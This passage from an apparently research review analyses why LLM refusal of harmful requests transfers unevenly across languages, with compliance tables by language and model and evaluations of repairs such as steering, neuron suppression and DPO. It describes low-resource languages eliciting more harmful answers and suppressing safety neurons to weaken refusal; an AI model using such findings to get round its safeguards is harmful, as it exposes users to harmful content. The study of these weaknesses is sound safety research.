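Removing the Hindi features made Llama and Qwen write much less of their answers in Hindi, while Gemma mostly continued in Hindi. In the Vietnamese experiment, the share of lines in Vietnamese fell by 61 percentage points in Qwen, 5 in Gemma and less than 1 in Llama. When Upadhyaya and Sikdar repeated the Qwen experiment with safety features nearly perpendicular to the language features, the model kept answering in Vietnamese, but harmful answers fell by 2.4 points instead of 4.

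The gains in safety may be smaller than they look, because the judges were told to count incoherent or repetitive answers as safe. In Llama and Qwen, more than a fifth of the answers were less than fully fluent after the Hindi intervention, so damage to the text could explain some of the improvement. The Vietnamese result is puzzling because removing features associated with harmless answers should make harmful answers more common, yet they became less common in all three models.

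The evidence on language is stronger, and safety and language could plausibly overlap in the later layers. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for steering models between languages, also finds that language-specific structure appears mainly in later layers. A late repair may therefore need a check that the model still answers in the user's language. Upadhyaya and Sikdar point out that the weight edits Liang and colleagues use could also change the response language wherever safety and language are entangled.

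### Checking the finished answer

A repair can also check the finished answer without changing the computation that produced it. Zhang et al. and Xie et al. both compare their methods with Self Defense, in which a model examines its own answer for harm. On MultiJail, average compliance with the check fell from 10% to 6% for Gemma 2 9B but rose from 29% to 35% for Llama 3.1 8B. A check that only withholds answers can't create harmful ones, so some other difference between the two Llama runs must explain the increase.

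Even with the check, Llama answered 60% of harmful requests in Bengali. This may be because a model that misses the harm in a Bengali request is likely to miss it in its own Bengali answer too. The results on AdvBench-x look much better, but both papers give exactly the same figures for Llama and Gemma in every language, which suggests a copying error.

### Does a working repair show where refusal sits?

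A successful repair at layer *k* does not show that safety is located at layer *k*, because anything added to the residual stream at one layer remains available to all later layers. Suppose a model refuses when a harm signal above 5 reaches its last layers. English requests produce a signal of 6 by layer 10, Yoruba requests produce only 3, and the later layers pass the signal on unchanged. The fault lies before layer 10, but adding 3 at layer 10, 15 or 20 would restore refusal in Yoruba, and so would lowering the threshold to 2.

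Repairs can also work at different layers in real models. Upadhyaya and Sikdar's changes at layer 19 reduced harmful answers in all three models, although neither the Vietnamese nor the Chinese safety features were strongest at that layer in any of them. In Sarvam-30B, steering worked at several depths, and so did weakening attention in late layers. A successful change at one layer shows that later layers can use the change, but not that the model's safety behavior is normally determined at that layer.

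Training is even less informative about location, because changing a few weights in many layers changes what all the other weights receive. Miao and colleagues provide a useful control. They trained random pathways of the same total size on the same data:

| Model | Test set | Original compliance | After training random pathways | After training safety pathways | Share of the gain from random pathways |
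|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench-x | 20.9% | 1.6% | 0.9% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MultiJail | 31.9% | 9.0% | 5.0% | 85% |
| Gemma 2 9B | AdvBench-x | 7.8% | 3.7% | 0.2% | 54% |
| Gemma 2 9B | MultiJail | 10.9% | 9.6% | 2.5% | 16% |
| Qwen3-8B | AdvBench-x | 14.4% | 6.9% | 1.8% | 60% |
| Qwen3-8B | MultiJail | 28.1% | 26.9% | 8.3% | 6% |

In Llama, training almost any pathways on these data would have produced most of the improvement, whereas in Qwen on MultiJail, nearly all of the improvement depended on which pathways were trained. In Zhang and colleagues' control, random attention neurons similarly provided 83% of the gain in Llama on AdvBench-x but 4% in Qwen on MultiJail. A low compliance rate after targeted training therefore shows that the choice of target mattered only if a random control fails to produce a similar reduction.

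Suppressing neurons gives better evidence, since switching off random ones had little effect in any of the three studies. It shows that the selected neurons contribute to refusal, but not how. They might recognize harm, carry that information forward or help to write the refusal. Also, the random neurons in Xie and colleagues' control matched the kernel in number and position, but not in strength of response. Neurons that respond strongly to harmful prompts score higher on the measure used to select the kernel, so zeroing the kernel probably changes the computation more than zeroing random neurons does.

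The studies also found their targets wherever they looked. Zhang and colleagues searched only attention, while Miao and colleagues and Xie and colleagues searched only feed-forward networks, and all three could weaken refusal by suppressing what they found. Refusal probably depends on many components working together, and a developer can influence it through several of them. The following table sorts the repairs by where they act:

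| Repair | Place | Evidence for the place | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation first | before | true by design | may lose harmful intent; extra computation |
| Classifier at the bottleneck (Yang and colleagues) | reads within, trains the whole model | measured the shared band and compared layers | weaker when harm is implicit |
| Shared safety neurons (Zhang and colleagues) | attention, depth unclear | suppression; English anchor assumed | little change in general ability |
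| Safety kernel (Xie and colleagues) | feed-forward outputs, depth unclear | suppression; neurons shared by six languages, but no band measured | small loss in mathematics in Llama |
| Shared safety pathways (Miao and colleagues) | feed-forward, depth unclear | suppression; middle layers noted only after training | little change in general ability |
| Sparse weight editing (Liang and colleagues) | feed-forward, depth unclear | English anchor assumed | more harmful answers in Hebrew in Llama |
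| Changing safety features (Upadhyaya and Sikdar) | mostly after | measured safety features and sharing at every layer | can change the output language and reduce fluency |
| Self-check of the answer | after | true by design | missed most harmful Bengali answers in Llama |

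## Whether closeness to English predicts which languages inherit refusal

If refusal depends on an English-like stage, languages that a model processes more like English should inherit more of the refusal it learned in English. Several studies report refusal by language, which makes a rough check easy, but a proper check is harder because the languages closest to English also tend to have more training text, more safety data and better machine translation.

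### Why Llama refuses more often in Thai than in Japanese

Wang and colleagues measured compliance with 572 harmful prompts in each of 14 languages. One percentage point is about six prompts, so small differences mean little. The last column marks the languages that Llama 3.1 officially supports.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Supported by Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
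| English | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% | yes |
| French | 2.3% | 12.4% | 1.9% | yes |
| Spanish | 2.4% | 8.7% | 2.6% | yes |
| Italian | 2.6% | 9.6% | 1.0% | yes |
| Dutch | 3.0% | 16.1% | 1.7% | no |
| German | 3.5% | 13.5% | 1.4% | yes |
| Russian | 3.8% | 9.6% | 2.6% | no |
| Arabic | 6.1% | 16.3% | 3.8% | no |
| Polish | 9.1% | 12.4% | 2.4% | no |
| Thai | 10.0% | 21.0% | 4.5% | yes |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 14.9% | 3.1% | no |
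| Japanese | 25.0% | 22.2% | 5.4% | no |
| Korean | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% | no |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% | no |

The extremes fit the prediction. English and its Western European neighbors mostly have low compliance rates, and Yoruba has by far the highest in every model. The languages in between fit less well. Dutch is one of the closest relatives of English, yet Qwen complied more often in Dutch than in Russian, Polish or Chinese, and Llama complied more often in Polish than in Arabic.

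At least five properties of a language could produce such differences: how close it is to English inside the model, how much pretraining text it has, whether safety training covered it, how finely the tokenizer splits it, and how well the model handles it overall. These properties are usually correlated, so the most informative languages are those that don't follow the usual pattern.

Thai is unrelated to English and has its own script. *Can you map it to English?* (Ravisankar, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares models' internal vectors across languages and reports that Thai and Hindi were less aligned with English than Spanish and German were. Yet Llama complied with 10% of harmful requests in Thai, compared with 25% in Japanese and 29% in Korean. The most likely reason is that Meta safety-tuned Llama 3 for eight languages, and Thai is one of the eight languages that Llama 3.1 supports.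 The others are English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish.

Results from the other models support this explanation. They don't show a similar gap, as they should if refusing were simply easier in Thai. In Qwen, the three rates are within 2.4 points of one another, too close to rank, and in Gemma the gap between Thai and Japanese is under one point. Newer models tested by Neuwinger and colleagues show much the same contrast. Llama-3.3-70B gave harmful answers to 4.5% of their translated prompts in Thai, 11.0% in Korean and 14.5% in Japanese. For Olmo-3.1-32B, an open model from another developer, the rates were 12.2%, 15.4% and 9.7%, so Japanese was the safest of the three.

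Translation quality probably doesn't explain Llama's gap between Thai and Korean. When Wang and colleagues translated the prompts back into English, the Thai ones matched the originals slightly less well than the Korean ones. General ability doesn't explain the high Korean rate either. Krasnodębska and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B answered 48% of general-knowledge questions correctly in Korean and 50% in Polish, yet it complied about three times as often in Korean as in Polish.

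But official support for a language doesn't ensure that a model refuses harmful prompts in it as reliably as in English. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 20.7% of Neuwinger and colleagues' prompts in Hindi, which it supports, compared with 8.5% in Dutch and 9.2% in Russian, which it doesn't. The rate was about 31% in both Bengali and Nepali, which are related to Hindi but unsupported, so support may have helped without closing the gap with English. Support probably also came with more ordinary Thai and Hindi examples, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of safety data.

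*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) points out that separating the effects of pretraining from those of safety training requires knowing how much of each kind of data a model had in each language. Developers seldom publish these amounts, and a list of supported languages is a crude substitute.

### A rank correlation of −0.9

Wang and colleagues attribute failures outside English to weak separation between harmful and harmless prompts. Ivanova measured this separation in Qwen2.5-14B for five languages, using the same silhouette score. One can test whether it tracks compliance by ranking the languages on each measure, from highest to lowest:

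| Language | Separation | Rank | Compliance | Rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.356 | 1 | 4.9% | 5 | 16 |
| Belarusian | 0.169 | 2 | 24.7% | 4 | 4 |
| Yoruba | 0.085 | 3 | 61.5% | 3 | 0 |
| Tajik | 0.065 | 4 | 92.0% | 1 | 9 |
| Bashkir | 0.046 | 5 | 87.9% | 2 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 38. Spearman's rank correlation for *n* languages is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 38) / (5 × 24) = −0.9

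A value of −1 would mean that compliance always rises as separation falls. Only Tajik and Bashkir are out of order, so the relationship looks very strong.

Five languages are too few to support a firm conclusion, however. Of the 120 ways to order five items, ten give a correlation at least this far from zero in either direction, so chance alone would produce such a result about one time in twelve.

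A much simpler predictor, the technology resources available for each language, does at least as well. Ivanova lists each language's class on an existing 0-to-5 scale of these resources. English is in class 5, Belarusian in 3, Yoruba in 2, and Tajik and Bashkir in 1. Ranking the languages by class gives a correlation with compliance of −0.97. Tajik and Bashkir may therefore have low separation and high compliance because Qwen saw little text in either language.

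The relationship also varies between models. Wang and colleagues' scores for English, German, Chinese, Thai and Yoruba give a rank correlation of −1.0 in Gemma, −0.3 in Qwen2.5 7B and −0.1 in Llama. Adding Japanese, Korean and Russian, for which Gemma and Qwen scores are also available, changes those two models' correlations to −0.8 and −0.2. In both models, harmful and harmless prompts are less separated in Thai than in Japanese or Korean, but Thai has the lowest compliance rate of the three, so separation cannot explain Thai's lower rate.

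A correlation between separation and compliance would not establish an English pivot, even if it held in every model. The separation score compares harmful and harmless prompts within one language, so a Bashkir score does not measure how close Bashkir is to English. The same correlation could appear in a model whose middle layers were not tied to any one language, if the languages it had learned best also had the clearest separation and the lowest compliance.

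The direction of cause is also uncertain, because weak separation between harmful and harmless prompts could be partly a result of the failure to refuse. Ivanova took her vectors from a position after the user's instruction, where Zhao and colleagues found that vectors largely reflect whether the model will refuse. The vectors for harmful and harmless prompts should therefore be far apart in English if Qwen is about to refuse only the harmful ones, and close together in Bashkir if it is about to answer both.

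### What closeness to English does predict

Two studies measured closeness to English directly, but neither looked at refusal. The earlier one, *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024), trained models to avoid toxic text. It used DPO, which trains a model to prefer one text in a pair over the other. All 24,576 pairs were in English, and each contained a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same prompt.

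The training also reduced toxic output in 17 other languages. mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 46.8% of prompts before this training and 3.9% after it. The rate fell from 64.2% to 20.1% in Llama 3 8B and from 56.8% to 23.2% in Aya-23 8B. These reductions may be smaller partly because the two models were trained with a lighter method that changed less than 2% of their parameters.

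To explain the differences between languages, Li and colleagues used a retrieval test. They gave mGPT 200 toxic prompts in English and in another language, checked how often a prompt's vector was closest to that of its own translation, and averaged this accuracy over all layers. Languages with higher accuracy had larger reductions in toxicity (correlation 0.73), so retrieval accuracy accounts for about half of the variation in toxicity reduction between languages (0.73² ≈ 0.53).

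The four languages with the smallest reductions, Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, also had the least training text of the 17, so the study cannot separate the effect of closeness to English from that of training share. But Czech is written in the Latin alphabet and is distantly related to English, which suggests that its small reduction was due more to its small share of the training text than to its distance from English.

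English was also the only language used for safety training, which makes the correlation harder to interpret. It might appear because English is the model's internal hub, or because safety training spreads best to languages close to whichever language it used. Repeating the experiment with Spanish training data would help to distinguish these explanations. If the second is right, closeness to Spanish should then predict which languages inherit refusal better than closeness to English does.

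The mechanism also differs from that of refusal. Li and colleagues traced much of the toxic text in mGPT to 36 neurons that promoted toxic words in several languages at once. Lowering the activity of these neurons cut average toxicity scores from 0.175 to 0.032, and DPO also lowered their activity. Suppressing such neurons can make a model less toxic, but to refuse, it has to recognize a harmful request and write a different kind of answer. Li and colleagues contrast their result with earlier studies in which refusal transferred poorly.

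Ravisankar and colleagues asked whether closeness to English predicts success on individual questions, which largely avoids the problem of comparing languages with different amounts of training text. They took multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly in English, then compared those it also got right in another language with those it got wrong. One of their measures counts a question as aligned if the vector for each passage-and-answer pair in, say, French is closer to the vector for the same pair in English than to the vector for an English pair with a different answer.

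In 30 of 33 comparisons, Llama 3.1 8B showed higher alignment on the questions it got right, but only eight of the differences were statistically significant. The researchers then patched vectors from the English runs into the failed runs. As a control, they patched in a vector from an unrelated English question whose correct answer had the same letter, to test whether the original vector worked just by carrying that letter.

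On 148 Italian reading questions, copying the English vector at layer 14 of 32 corrected 68.9% of the failures. For 41.2% of the questions, the matching English vector worked and the control did not. Llama's middle layers can therefore use information from English to answer a question in Italian.

This is good causal evidence that an English representation can repair a failure, but it doesn't show that the representation has to be English. Ravisankar and colleagues copied vectors only from English. A vector from a correct Spanish run might have worked as well, and probably would have if the middle layers use a language-neutral form. They also tested only reading comprehension and common-sense questions. An English vector that helps a model understand an Italian passage might not help it refuse a harmful Italian request.

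No study appears to have compared a lens-based measure of the English pivot with refusal rates across languages. The closest available measure is Lim and colleagues' logit-lens ratio between the prompt's language and English. They applied it to several models, including Qwen2.5 7B, and Wang and colleagues measured refusals in a model of the same size and generation. Comparing the two sets of results would be a first test, but with only fourteen languages, it would be hard to separate the effect of closeness to English from that of each language's share of the training data.

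### Training refusal in one language and testing it in twelve

Krasnodębska and colleagues removed one of the rival explanations by controlling the language of safety training. They used DPO to retrain Llama models whose refusal had been disabled. The training data came from RefusEU, their dataset of harmful questions in 12 European languages, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The test set had 1,400 questions per language.

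They count English, German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese as high-resource and Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian as low-resource. The table gives the average share of harmful answers in each group:

| Training languages | Examples | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusal disabled) | 0 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
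| English only | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English-only training is insufficient. The 70-billion-parameter model's results support this, since it still gave harmful answers to 9.1% of questions in the low-resource languages after English-only training. But the smaller model gave harmful answers less often after English-only training (2.5% on average over all 12 languages) than after training on a balanced mix of all twelve (3.5%). The study's text describes the balanced mix as best for both sizes, which these figures contradict. The smaller model's low rates should be treated with some caution, because English-only training also made it answer in a different language from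 the question in several cases.

The balanced set was also 12 times the size of the English one, so some of the larger model's improvement may have come from more examples rather than more languages.

The differences between languages in the larger model are more informative. After English-only training, it gave harmful answers to 0.2% of Spanish questions, 0.4% of French ones and 1.4% of German ones, although German is the most closely related to English. The rate was 3.2% in Czech but 13.5% in Slovak. The two languages are largely mutually intelligible and about equally distant from English, so linguistic distance can't explain this fourfold difference. Czech has roughly twice as many speakers and more text online, so a larger share of the training data is a likelier explanation for its lower rate.

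Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the smaller model on one language at a time. English training reduced harmful answers more than training in the test language did for seven of the 11 other languages, which suggests that transfer does not depend mainly on having examples in the right language. In Latvian, the rate of harmful answers was 6.2% after English training, 7.3% after French training and 8.1% after Latvian training, so a strong source language other than English can also work better than the test language.

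The study reports especially good transfer between related languages, such as Portuguese and Spanish, but the pattern isn't general. Latvian training removed 57% of harmful answers in Lithuanian, a closely related language, compared with 75% in French and 70% in Slovak.

The same runs roughly test whether English acts as a hub. If every language passed through an English-like stage, training in Latvian should change refusal in English at least as much as in other languages. But Latvian training reduced harmful answers in English by 53%, the smallest reduction in any of the 12 languages. Lithuanian training reduced them by 64%, and only German had a smaller reduction. These results are weak evidence against a strong hub, in which anything trained in another language would transfer to English, because there was only one run per language and the procedure that disabled refusal may have worked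 most thoroughly in English.

A language's final rate of harmful answers partly reflects its starting rate, so percentage reductions are a fairer measure of transfer. With refusal disabled, the smaller model gave harmful answers to only 26% of questions in German but 79% in Polish. Some refusals may have survived in German, or the automatic judges may have missed more harmful answers there.

Training on more languages seems to make the choice of languages less important. When Neuwinger and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 43 non-English languages, harmful answers fell from 16.0% to 2.0% in those languages and from 16.0% to 2.1% in 16 others. The gap was slightly larger in Apertus-8B, where the final rates were 1.1% in the trained languages and 2.3% in the others.

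They also used MultiJail to test a public model trained with RefusEU. It gave almost no harmful answers even in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, although RefusEU contains only European languages. But the original Llama had averaged only 4.3% harmful answers in those three languages under their judge, so there was little room to improve. The results also don't show how many harmless requests the trained model refused.

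Miao and colleagues found less complete transfer. Their method consistently did worse using refusals in high-resource languages alone than when it also included the weaker languages. A model can therefore learn much of what it needs from a few well-resourced languages, but not reliably all of it. One difference between the studies is that Neuwinger and colleagues' training set already included low-resource languages such as Yoruba, Amharic and Swahili.

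### Smaller gaps and different rankings in newer models

In some recent models, refusal rates differ little between languages, so closeness to English has little to predict. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* tested the effect of translating different parts of a prompt into Spanish and Chinese. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, refused 97.4% to 99.5% of harmful prompts across the nine configurations tested. Both languages are well-resourced, so the result is little evidence about less-resourced languages such as Yoruba. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a multilingual testing exercise that gave human judgments precedence over automatic ones, found that safeguards in other languages tended to lag slightly behind English. The lag varied with the type of harm, with protection weakest against jailbreaks and strongest against intellectual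 property violations.

Neuwinger and colleagues' test of open models covers many more languages. Qwen3.5-27B gave harmful answers to 0.3% of English prompts, an average of 0.4% across 59 other languages, and only 1.2% even in Zulu. Apertus-v1.5-8B also had a low average outside English, at 1.9%, but its rate reached 15.5% in Yoruba and 11.1% in Hausa.

Models with larger gaps don't rank the languages alike:

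| Language | Llama-3.3-70B | Olmo-3.1-32B | Gemma-4-31B | Apertus-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8.0% | 0.2% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| French | 1.4% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 3.7% |
| Hungarian | 1.2% | 21.9% | 2.3% | 24.0% |
| Luxembourgish | 4.5% | 15.4% | 4.1% | 11.3% |
| Japanese | 14.5% | 9.7% | 1.9% | 14.3% |
| Amharic | 9.6% | 7.8% | 4.7% | 9.0% |
| Yoruba | 16.0% | 16.8% | 4.1% | 10.9% |

Hungarian is unrelated to English, and it is among the safest languages in Llama but the least safe in Apertus-70B. Its linguistic distance from English is the same for both models, so that distance can't explain both results. One model might represent Hungarian as closer to English than the other does, which could explain the difference, but this would need to be measured in the same models.

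The Llama column is perhaps the best evidence that closeness to English matters more than training share. Luxembourgish has far less text than Japanese, yet Llama gave harmful answers three times as often in Japanese. The rate was only 1.0% in Swiss German, which also has little written text. But Luxembourgish and Swiss German are both close to German, which Llama supports, so refusal could have spread from German without any special role for English. Olmo, by contrast, was safer in Japanese than in Luxembourgish.

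English isn't always the safest language. Llama-3.3-70B gave harmful answers more often in English than in 44 of the 59 other languages. This shouldn't happen if other languages inherit a weakened copy of English refusal. Neuwinger and colleagues counted only harmful answers, not every failure to refuse, which may explain the result. A model may write its most useful harmful answers in English and vaguer ones in other languages.

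Weak ability in a language could make a model look safer. Olmo-3.1-32B gave harmful answers to 7.8% of prompts in Amharic but 24.4% in Greek, a language with much more training text. The model may write Amharic too poorly to help anyone do harm. Safety training lowered the smaller Olmo-3-7B's rate of harmful answers in almost every language but raised it from 5.8% to 23.1% in Amharic, perhaps because training on Amharic text made its answers more coherent. Harmful answers may therefore be most common at intermediate ability, where a model understands a request well enough to help but hasn't learned to refuse it. A rank correlation would miss this pattern because it measures only how consistently harmful answers rise or fall as ability increases.

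The choice of judge can also change the apparent gap. Neuwinger and colleagues had two additional models re-judge 5,000 answers. For Apertus-8B, their main judge found 4.1 points more harmful answers in translation than in English on one test set, while one of the additional judges found 1.6 points fewer. All three judges agreed on the direction of Llama 3.1 8B's larger gap on the same test. Absolute rates differ even more between studies. Miao and colleagues reported a rate of 31.9% for Llama 3.1 8B on MultiJail, while Neuwinger and colleagues reported 3.3%. One can compare languages within a study that used the same judge throughout, but a correlation between closeness to English and rates pooled from several studies could mostly reflect differences between judges.
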